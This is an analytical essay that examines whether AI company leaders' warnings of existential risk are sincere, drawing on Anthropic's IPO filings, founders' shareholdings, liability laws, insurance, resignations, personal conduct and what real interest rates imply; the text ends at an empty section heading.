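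Anthropic's statements to the public and to investors conflict most clearly on speed. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In a draft of the prospectus from the same month, the company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes the draft and notes that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. Frequent releases are compatible with slower progress if each model improves less on the last, but an investor and a reader of the essay could easily form different ideas of how fast Anthropic plans to move.

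None of this is strong evidence of insincerity. A prospectus also helps protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic would probably include the bland sentence about existential risk whether or not its leaders believe the risk is large. However, the difference between Hubinger's post and the prospectus fits Coxon's claim that Anthropic's leaders soften their language for outsiders.

### What researchers outside the companies think

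The best evidence that the worry extends beyond the companies is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences (summarized in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put at least a 10 percent chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent said that AI safety research should get more priority.

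This 10 percent differs from Hubinger's because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the wording Alexander quotes sets no deadline. A researcher could give that answer while thinking extinction in the next decade very unlikely. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on the world, and worried researchers may have been more eager to take part. Alexander thinks the figures would be higher today, which is plausible after two years of rapid progress but is still a guess.

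Well-known people in AI disagree widely about the risk. Alexander quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and left Google in 2023, as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Axios reports his estimate for extinction as 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, once gave a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. That is far higher than any estimate OpenAI's chief executive has given in recent years.

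In the survey, ordinary academics with nothing to gain from a share offering say much the same about the risk as Amodei does. Their agreement makes it less likely that the companies invented the fear, though it doesn't show that the risk is 10 percent.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics make several charges, one of which is that warning of danger helps sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely handle work emails, and that investors putting in such large sums need to believe they are buying something that powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

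Serazio, a professor of communication, adds that the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", and that they can be alarmism and advertising at once. This is sensible, but it means his argument can hardly show whether AI leaders believe their warnings, since a sincere warning might impress investors as much as an insincere one. It isn't clear that investors were impressed, because Lennard, a critic of the companies, notes that AI stocks had fallen during the wave of warnings in September 2026. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, so a reputation for caution may help it commercially more than a reputation for danger.

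Another charge is that the warnings are a distraction. Lennard supports this by pointing out that they came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with those in earlier industries. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and the nuclear industry always minimized the danger of its reactors. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method, which is to talk up future dangers so that present ones look small.

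Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law aimed at present harms such as discrimination. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising the American companies' voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the law. Kayser-Bril admits that the executives probably never planned this together and just saw how well the story worked.

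That may be how the warnings worked in Brussels, but it is weak evidence of why people gave them. The comparison with tobacco even suggests that the warnings were sincere, because companies accused of selling something dangerous usually deny it. When a company makes the accusation itself, an obvious explanation is that it believes it. Kayser-Bril's stronger point is that none of the executives who asked for a moratorium observed it. This counts against the restraint explanation, but hardly against the race explanation.

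The accusation that gives AI leaders the clearest motive is regulatory capture, meaning that companies seek rules that protect them from competitors. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term to describe Amodei's latest proposals. Karpf is suspicious whether or not Amodei is sincere, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that applied to every company would benefit the one in the lead.

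Lovely counters that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which he calls the first real American attempt at binding safety rules for AI. Companies that wanted regulation to shut out their rivals would presumably have welcomed it. Anthropic isn't among the three, so the argument is a weaker defense of Amodei than of the other leaders. The warnings have also led to proposals that no AI company would ask for. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones called for an international treaty and wrote that "governments must now step in" whether the talk was real fear or "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

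Lovely argues that if fear of extinction were good for business, we would expect many chief executives across the technology industry to encourage it. But as of late 2024, Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google was less dismissive, and in 2025 called the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

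This seriously weakens the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that a few companies gain from fear, because the companies are in different positions. Nvidia does well whichever laboratory wins and has a strong incentive to keep buyers from worrying. Anthropic sells little besides its models and has built its reputation on safety. A reader commenting on Lovely's article made a similar point about differing market strategies. Still, at least one executive thought early on that the warnings were bad for business. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg invites Musk to a meeting in 2014 and asks him to tone down his warnings, for fear that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to do harm.

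Axios recalled in a June 2025 column that Amodei had answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that nobody asks "what if they're right?" That is a good question about whether the warnings are true, but answering it wouldn't establish the motives behind them, because someone with bad motives can give a true warning.

### What the early statements prove

The strongest evidence of sincerity dates from before Amodei had anything to sell. In October 2013 he took part in a debate about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. The other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, later co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the record runs to 62 pages. Alexander points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then and that Amodei didn't work in technology. He had no investors to impress, and it is very unlikely that he would have spent his time this way if the subject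 didn't interest him.

In a podcast interview in July 2017, when Amodei was an employee at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's proposal resembles the plan Amodei published in September 2026, which again called for companies to coordinate first and governments later, so Amodei evidently didn't come up with the plan for the sake of the share offering.

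Altman's early statements are weaker evidence because, unlike Amodei in 2013, he soon had something to gain from the warning. His blog post of February 2015 appeared nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, but only four months before the remark he made while co-founding it. Although he may well have believed what he said, he was about to start an organization whose appeal depended partly on the danger he described.

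It is very hard to maintain the simple version of the hype explanation for Amodei, that he made up the fear to sell a product. But the early record doesn't show how strong his fear is now. Altman's stated concern shifted from the greatest threat to humanity to the labor market in under ten years, and a founder who became richer and busier could lose a conviction without announcing it. The record also doesn't settle why Amodei speaks when he does. He had no company for a slowdown to protect in 2013, but in September 2026 he had the leading one, a few weeks from a share offering, and the same sincere belief had become much more convenient to express.

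## What developers own and what they could lose

At the end of September 2026, each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 232 and 244 million shares, including some options and stock awards, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Each stake was about 1.4 percent of the company and was worth about $20 billion at the $83 price of the November 2026 share offering. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since the beginning and is often called a co-founder too, but Anthropic doesn't count him among the seven and hasn't disclosed his stake.

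Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the company's initial public offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. *Anthropic prices initial public offering* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares in total, exactly seven times the number each founder sold.

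The founders sold only about 1.4 percent of their holdings, which hardly looks like an attempt to get out. Novaknown makes the sale sound opportunistic, because they got a price that "the frenzy had already raised" before the public could trade. But the first public trade was at $111.50, so each founder received about $96 million less than they would have at that price. Five days later the shares closed at $81.91, which made the founders' price look good again.

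Still, $280 million is enough to make a family rich for generations, so the founders no longer need Anthropic to succeed. But a 1 percent rise in the share price is worth about $200 million to each of them. That is about eleven times what Dario Amodei earned in 2025, which was nearly $18 million according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

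### The promise to give away 80 percent

The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares is worth much more than it was in January, when each founder was estimated to have $3.7 billion. A founder who gives away 80 percent of $20 billion keeps $4 billion, slightly more than the entire January estimate.

Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. The pledges therefore cost the founders nothing until they give. Amodei seems to have started. Lichtenberg found another 4.6 million shares listed under Amodei's name but held in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Amodei still votes those shares but no longer owns them. At $83 each, they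 were worth about $380 million, which is more than he received for the shares he sold but only about 2 percent of what he has promised.

If the founders donate what they have pledged, a one-dollar rise in the share price would be worth about $48 million to each of them personally, instead of $240 million. This weakens their motive to hurry, but perhaps by less than four fifths, because donors also want more to give. A founder who plans to spend the money on fighting malaria could even see a higher share price as a moral reason to go faster.

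### Who controls Anthropic

The founders could give away the money and still keep control. They jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that shareholders generally decide, and no claim on profits. Founders can give away up to 98 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the offering and stay in the LLC. If all seven gave away that much, they would together own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic and control most of the votes on those matters.

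The founders decide by majority how to use the special share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

However, the founders' votes fill only three of the seven board seats, two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei occupy. The other four directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public purpose. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The four current trustees are a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a physicist and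 Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view.

On paper, the trust is the best check on the incentives of ownership, because the trustees gain nothing when the share price rises. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They work mainly through the directors they choose, and directors can own shares. Chris Liddell, one of the trust's directors, bought 60,240 shares in the offering for about $5 million. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust's strength is hard to judge from outside because its governing agreement isn't public, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's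 corporate structure*.

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so if the company hurries, the founders can't say that impatient shareholders forced them to.

They could more plausibly blame the bills. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The company's latest quarterly revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, which wouldn't cover those payments. Some of the contracts require a minimum payment even if customers leave, and Mills reports that missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale alongside it, so it could probably survive a pause of some months, but a long one could ruin it.

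### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

OpenAI has published much less. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a filing for a share offering and that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The public information about Altman's stake is older. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He has, however, invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit. Even so, his case suggests that a developer can push AI development very hard without owning shares in their company. The price of OpenAI's stock can't be his main motive unless he expects to receive some later.

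Altman also lacks the voting control that protects Anthropic's founders. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Employees were expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many were probably also loyal to Altman, but their shares gave them a financial reason to want him back.

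Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, press reports put Musk's stake at about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares and 79 percent of its votes. The June 2026 offering valued the company at $1.765 trillion, so even a 40 percent stake would have been worth about $700 billion. His stake is a poor measure of his exposure to AI, though, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If xAI failed, Musk would lose a smaller part of his fortune than the Amodeis would if Anthropic failed.

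Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and is now an employee of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet publishes the shareholdings of its directors and most senior officers, but its 2025 list didn't include him, so outsiders don't know what he owns. If he holds Alphabet stock, as seems likely, he gains a little when Anthropic, a rival, does well, because Google owns 13.4 percent of it.

Ordinary employees have had several chances to sell shares. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. Caproasia lists a report that Anthropic was planning a staff sale in February 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, far below what the company was worth by November. In its public offering, Anthropic let insiders below the top level, including employees and consultants, sell 10 percent of their locked-up shares, up to 315 million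 in total, as soon as trading began. The number they sold isn't public because they don't have to report their trades.

A few employees have given up equity on principle. Selling equity is much harder to interpret, because someone whose salary and savings both depend on one company has a good reason to sell some shares, whatever they believe about AI.

### What ownership can show

The founders have kept nearly all their shares, but this doesn't show that they don't really expect a catastrophe, nor does the $280 million show that they are cashing out before one.

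Suppose a founder is deciding whether to keep a share or sell it for $83. Let p be the chance of human extinction, and let V be what the founder expects the share to be worth later if humanity survives. After extinction, cash and shares are both worthless. Selling is worth (1 − p) × $83, and keeping is worth (1 − p) × V. Both values are multiplied by 1 − p, so the founder should keep the share whenever V is greater than $83, whether p is 1 percent or 50 percent.

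This assumes that the founder would spend the money at the same time either way. Someone who expected to die soon might prefer to sell and enjoy the money now. But even Hubinger's estimate, about 1 percent a year, is a weak reason to hurry, and a person who has just received $280 million already has plenty to spend.

If a court closed Anthropic, a rival overtook it, or its models helped cause a large but survivable disaster, its shares, unlike cash, would lose most of their value. So keeping more than 98 percent of their fortunes in Anthropic suggests that the founders don't expect it to fail or be shut down soon.

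Even that is weak evidence, because they had other reasons to keep their shares. A large sale by the founders would have alarmed the investors they were trying to attract, and the terms of the offering prevent them from selling more for about 180 days. In May 2027 they can sell 29 percent of their holdings. If they sell as much as they can and keep the proceeds, that will be a sign that they doubt Anthropic's future, but it won't show what they think about human extinction.

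### How limited liability changes the gamble

A developer's shareholdings are better evidence of their incentives than of their beliefs. Shareholders profit if AI succeeds, and limited liability caps their losses if it does harm.

Suppose that Anthropic, which is worth about $1.5 trillion, is considering whether to release a model early. If the release goes well, the company will be worth $100 billion more. If it goes badly, the model will do $5 trillion of damage. Owners who had to pay for all the damage should approve the release only if the chance of disaster was below about 2 percent (100 ÷ 5,100). But the shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their limit is 6.25 percent (100 ÷ 1,600). If the damage were $50 trillion, the limit for owners who had to pay for all of it would fall to 0.2 percent, while the shareholders' limit would stay at 6.25 percent.

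Even with limited liability, each founder would lose about $20 billion if the company collapsed, which is a powerful reason to prevent anything that could destroy it. But that incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value, and the disasters Amodei describes are much bigger than that.

Victims would probably receive far less than $1.5 trillion. A company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and they wouldn't expect much from one that had just caused a catastrophe. Its cash is a better guide. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in October, and the money raised in November brings the total to nearly $250 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since. Here is how far different sums would go if each death cost $10 million in damages:

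| Source of money | Amount | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance | Up to $300 million | 30 |
| Anthropic's cash after the offering | About $250 billion | 25,000 |
| Anthropic's market value before a disaster | About $1.5 trillion | 150,000 |

An attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion on this basis, or 40 times Anthropic's cash. The victims might have to compete for that cash with suppliers Anthropic owes money to. They would first have to win in court, which could be difficult if a terrorist had carried out the attack and the model had only given advice.

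Developers do pay for smaller harms. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and paid the first $450 million in August 2026. The full settlement is less than 1 percent of the company's cash. So legal exposure gives a developer good reason to avoid ordinary lawsuits, but little reason to care whether a disaster kills one million people or ten million.

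### What insurers will cover

Insurance could in theory fill part of this gap. It would compensate victims and reward caution, because insurers charge careful customers less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes this argument about businesses that use AI.

Very little insurance is available to the developers themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that insurers refused both companies comprehensive cover for AI risks. OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks was about $300 million, though Semafor notes that this figure is disputed.

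The insurers' reluctance is reasonable. An insurer can cover a thousand factories because they are unlikely to all burn down at once, but a fault in one popular AI model could harm thousands of users at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Asianet Newsable, calls this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" and says that insurers can't afford to pay for it. Insurers also lack reliable data on past incidents to use in setting prices, as EconoFact explains.

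Businesses that merely use AI are better protected for now, because many ordinary cyber and liability policies cover some AI risks. But CSIS warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when these policies are renewed. If they do, a company that suffered or caused harm through a faulty model would have to pay for it or try to recover the money from the developer.

OpenAI has considered insuring itself, either by setting aside investors' money or by creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. This would help ensure that some money was available to pay claims. But most of it would still be OpenAI's own, and no independent insurer would check whether the company was careful enough to insure.

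The developer bears the whole cost of being careful, even though most of the benefit goes to other people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that delaying or restricting a model to test it further could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

### Which liability laws developers want

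A developer's position on liability law may be better evidence than a public warning, because a company that supports strong liability is agreeing to pay if its product does harm. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The law mainly requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It gives the victims of a disaster no new right to damages. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic now receives in revenue every eight minutes. Supporting the law was helpful, but it exposed Anthropic to hardly any additional risk of loss.

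An Illinois proposal, Senate Bill 3444, divided the companies more clearly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for the largest harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met the reporting requirement and was only negligent could therefore owe nothing for an accident that killed thousands.

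OpenAI's support for immunity from lawsuits shows that it was willing to have the public bear more of the cost of its mistakes, although its leaders share the physical danger. The support is not good evidence of how likely they think a disaster is. Immunity is worth more to a company that expects a disaster, but companies in many industries lobby for protection from lawsuits.

Anthropic's opposition to the bill is mild evidence of restraint. The company gave up little by opposing it, because without the bill it would remain under existing law and limited liability would still protect its shareholders.

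Anthropic also favored liability over regulation in 2024, when California was debating Senate Bill 1047. The company asked legislators to focus on penalties after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Liability is a sensible approach to accidents that a developer can afford to pay for. It works badly for a disaster that costs 40 times the developer's cash, and it can't work at all if no one survives to bring a lawsuit.

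## What people inside the labs do in their own lives

We might expect people who fear a catastrophe to act on it in their own lives by building a shelter, deciding against children, quitting their jobs or not saving for old age. Some people have done these things, though the clearest example, Nate Soares, doesn't build AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares still has the retirement account he opened as a Google engineer but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. Soares thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left.

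Soares's conduct matches his words, but he is an outside critic, so it isn't evidence of how developers live. Not saving is also ambiguous, because an engineer who stopped saving could be expecting either doom or abundance. According to Fortune, Musk told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity.

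### Shelters and children

Company leaders have said a little about shelters. In October 2023 an interviewer asked Altman whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker. He said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and added that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong", as Business Insider reported. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

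Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further that year, telling colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and adding that going in would be optional. The remark comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as described in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). Hao found two other people who said he often mentioned a bunker, according to an excerpt on Slashdot, so it was probably more than a single joke. But he said the scientists would need protection because governments would badly want such a powerful technology, so at least when he talked about the bunker, he was worried about people fighting over the AI.

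Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has the most impressive shelter, but he is the least useful example because he isn't known for warning about extinction. His estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai covers more than 2,300 acres and reportedly includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy source (Fortune, 2026). When Bloomberg asked him whether it was a doomsday bunker, he called it "just like a little shelter" (Smith, 2024). Rich people were also buying bunkers before the current alarm about AI. One luxury builder told Business Insider that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the five years up to 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

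The evidence about ordinary employees is thinner. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) mentions Anthropic staff looking at remote properties as private refuges, but it gives no names or numbers. The article doesn't support its headline's claim that tech workers are buying bunkers. It also describes a plan associated with Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic. Foundations linked to his company FTX discussed buying the Pacific island of Nauru and building shelters to survive a disaster that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity, but they never did.

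Family decisions are even harder to interpret. Altman announced the birth of a son in February 2025, and Musk has more than a dozen children and urges other people to have more. We can't tell from this how either man weighed the risk, or whether he expects the world to end. People who decide against children also rarely announce it, so the public record is bound to contain mostly parents.

### What it costs to leave

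Resigning is better evidence because it can cost a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander. Kokotajlo has said that the shares were most of his family's wealth. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it wouldn't take back shares from people who refused to sign, so he probably didn't lose the money. But he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere.

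Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares when he left the company in September 2026, because he had worked there for four months and employees had to stay for six before they owned any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Nobody has published the value of what Coxon gave up. Alexander says it was "likely" millions of dollars, which may be right if it includes everything he would have received by staying for years. Not waiting two more months cost him less. If his shares vested evenly over four years, a common arrangement, six months' work would have earned him an eighth of them. With an $8 million grant, that would still be $1 million.

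Fame does not easily explain why Coxon gave up his shares. His post had more than 115 million views within days, but he could have had much the same fame in November and kept the shares. The Korea Daily, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some aides close to President Trump see the resignation as a maneuver by effective altruists to win stricter regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Even if the aides are right, someone who sincerely feared AI might well give up money to get it regulated.

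Most resignations cost less money. Axios notes that researchers who had previously left over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind in September 2026 after working on a team that was trying to make AI cheaper and faster, which he wrote that he didn't think was good for people at the moment. His statement was clearly one of conscience, but there is no public figure for what leaving cost him.

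Resigning is strong evidence that an employee sincerely fears AI, but staying is almost no evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of sincerely frightened employees would give up a fortune to leave, and only 0.1 percent of the others would. Leaving would then multiply the odds that an employee is sincere by 20, raising a starting probability of 50 percent to about 95 percent. Staying would lower it only to 49.5 percent, because nearly everyone stays. Coxon's departure is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, but we can infer very little from it about his colleagues.

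### Why worried people stay

Many of those colleagues say they share his fears. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger still leads alignment research at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where his work included studies of how AI might seek power or deceive its makers. He then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

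The case for staying is that a worried researcher can improve the product and argue with the people in charge, and that a less worried one would otherwise take the job. A day or two before Coxon resigned, even Soares, who wants the whole enterprise stopped, advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead. Soares now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice.

Coxon has unintentionally given another argument for staying. At a Stanford event in November, he said that the labs give only "lip service" to slowing down, to appease their employees and avoid a "mass exodus" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If that is true, the companies fear losing their staff, and a thousand employees who might resign together could win large concessions in return for staying. Someone who has already resigned can no longer make that threat. Coxon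 also admitted that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

This argument is reasonable but suspiciously convenient, because it supports the choice that also pays best, and someone who stays for the money can make it in the same words. Like the companies' argument that a rival would be worse, it depends on how different the replacement would be. A safety researcher with rare skills can make it more convincingly than an engineer whose job is to make the models faster. We would learn more from employees who stayed and gave up their shares, because they would have kept the influence without the profit.

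### What a believer should do

Before treating an ordinary life as hypocrisy, we should work out how a sincere believer would live. Take Amodei's 25 percent and suppose, although he gave no date, that it means a 25 percent chance of death within ten years. If the danger is the same every year, the annual rate is

h = −ln(1 − 0.25) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9 percent. This works like a higher discount rate, which is the rate at which a person counts future benefits for less than present ones. Someone who already discounted the future by 2 percent a year should now discount it by 4.9 percent. That matters over decades, but plenty of people are that impatient without believing in any apocalypse.

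In a simple model of saving, a worker with log utility divides lifetime income between their working years and retirement. Without AI they would save 20 percent, which means they give retirement a quarter of the weight of their working years. If their probability of surviving to retirement is q, that weight falls to 0.25q, and the best share to save becomes 0.25q ÷ (1 + 0.25q).

| Chance of dying before retirement | Share of income to save |
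|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 58% (2.9% a year for 30 years) | 9.5% |
| 80% | 4.8% |

A believer in Amodei's figure should save about 20 percent less if the danger passes after ten years, and about 50 percent less if it continues until retirement. Kokotajlo's 80 percent would justify saving very little, but not nothing. One commenter in the online discussion *Rational retirement plans* concludes without any mathematics that short timelines are a reason to save only somewhat less, because reaching old age with nothing is miserable. The commenter adds that savings let a person quit a job and work on something more useful. A lab employee thinking of resigning should perhaps save more than usual.

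Tax rules and employers' contributions make retirement saving even weaker evidence of what employees in the United States expect. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved, a worker with a 75 percent chance of surviving to retirement can still expect $1.13 per dollar, before any investment returns. The law also limits what employees may pay into a 401(k) retirement account, to $24,500 for most people in 2026. An engineer earning $500,000 reaches that limit by saving about 5 percent of their salary, so contributing the maximum hardly shows confidence in the future.

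Whether it makes sense to build a shelter depends on which disaster someone expects. Food, water and a remote house could save a family in a pandemic, a long power cut or a period of unrest. They would be nearly useless against a hostile superintelligence, which could outwait or dig out anyone hiding from it. Amodei, who worries most about biological risks, therefore has a better reason to own a shelter than Soares does. Altman's answer to the bunker question was sensible, and someone who fully shared his view of the danger might not own a shelter.

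Whether to have children is a moral question that no discount rate can settle, because the parents would be accepting the risk for someone else. A couple who thought a child had a 75 percent chance of reaching age ten might decide that the life was still worth starting, or might find the idea unbearable. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and people raised families anyway, though most had little choice.

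An ordinary private life is weak evidence that a developer's warnings are insincere. For example, if 30 percent of sincere developers would visibly change their lives and 5 percent of insincere ones would do so for show, finding no visible change would lower the probability that a developer is sincere from 50 percent to only 42 percent.

### What interest rates imply

Economists have tried a version of the same test on everyone at once. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they also have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the standard model,

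r = ρ + h + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, h is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. If everyone believed in a 25 percent risk over ten years, h would add 2.9 percentage points to the interest rate.

Rapid growth could add more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that such an AI could raise world production tenfold or more. A tenfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 12 percent a year. With log utility (γ = 1), raising growth from 2 to 12 percent would add ten percentage points. The paper also predicts that people facing doom will bid up the price of things they can enjoy right away.

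Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make the fullest version of the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). They use the prices of inflation-linked bonds in several countries to check the model's main assumption, and find that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In an early version, from January 2023, they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI of either kind within the next 30 years. Long-term real rates in the United States were then around 1.5 percent, which leaves little room for an extra 2.9 points from existential risk, let alone ten points from faster growth.

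One objection is that traders who foresee extinction can hardly profit from it. They can borrow money and spend it beforehand, but lenders limit how much they can borrow, and nobody would be alive to collect winnings afterwards. A few thousand believers therefore can't move a market worth trillions of dollars, even if they are right. Fear can also lower interest rates, because workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and investors who expect a survivable disaster may pay more for safe government bonds. If most of the gains from AI go to a few shareholders, everyone else has no future wealth to spend in advance. High rates would be ambiguous too, since government deficits and borrowing for data centers can raise rates even if nobody expects utopia or extinction.

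I think the argument survives these objections as evidence about investors in general.

It is much weaker evidence about developers, who could sincerely expect a catastrophe that most bondholders don't. The equivalent test for a developer would be whether they borrow heavily at long fixed rates and spend the money now, but a founder with $280 million in cash has no need to borrow.

### A survey that would do better

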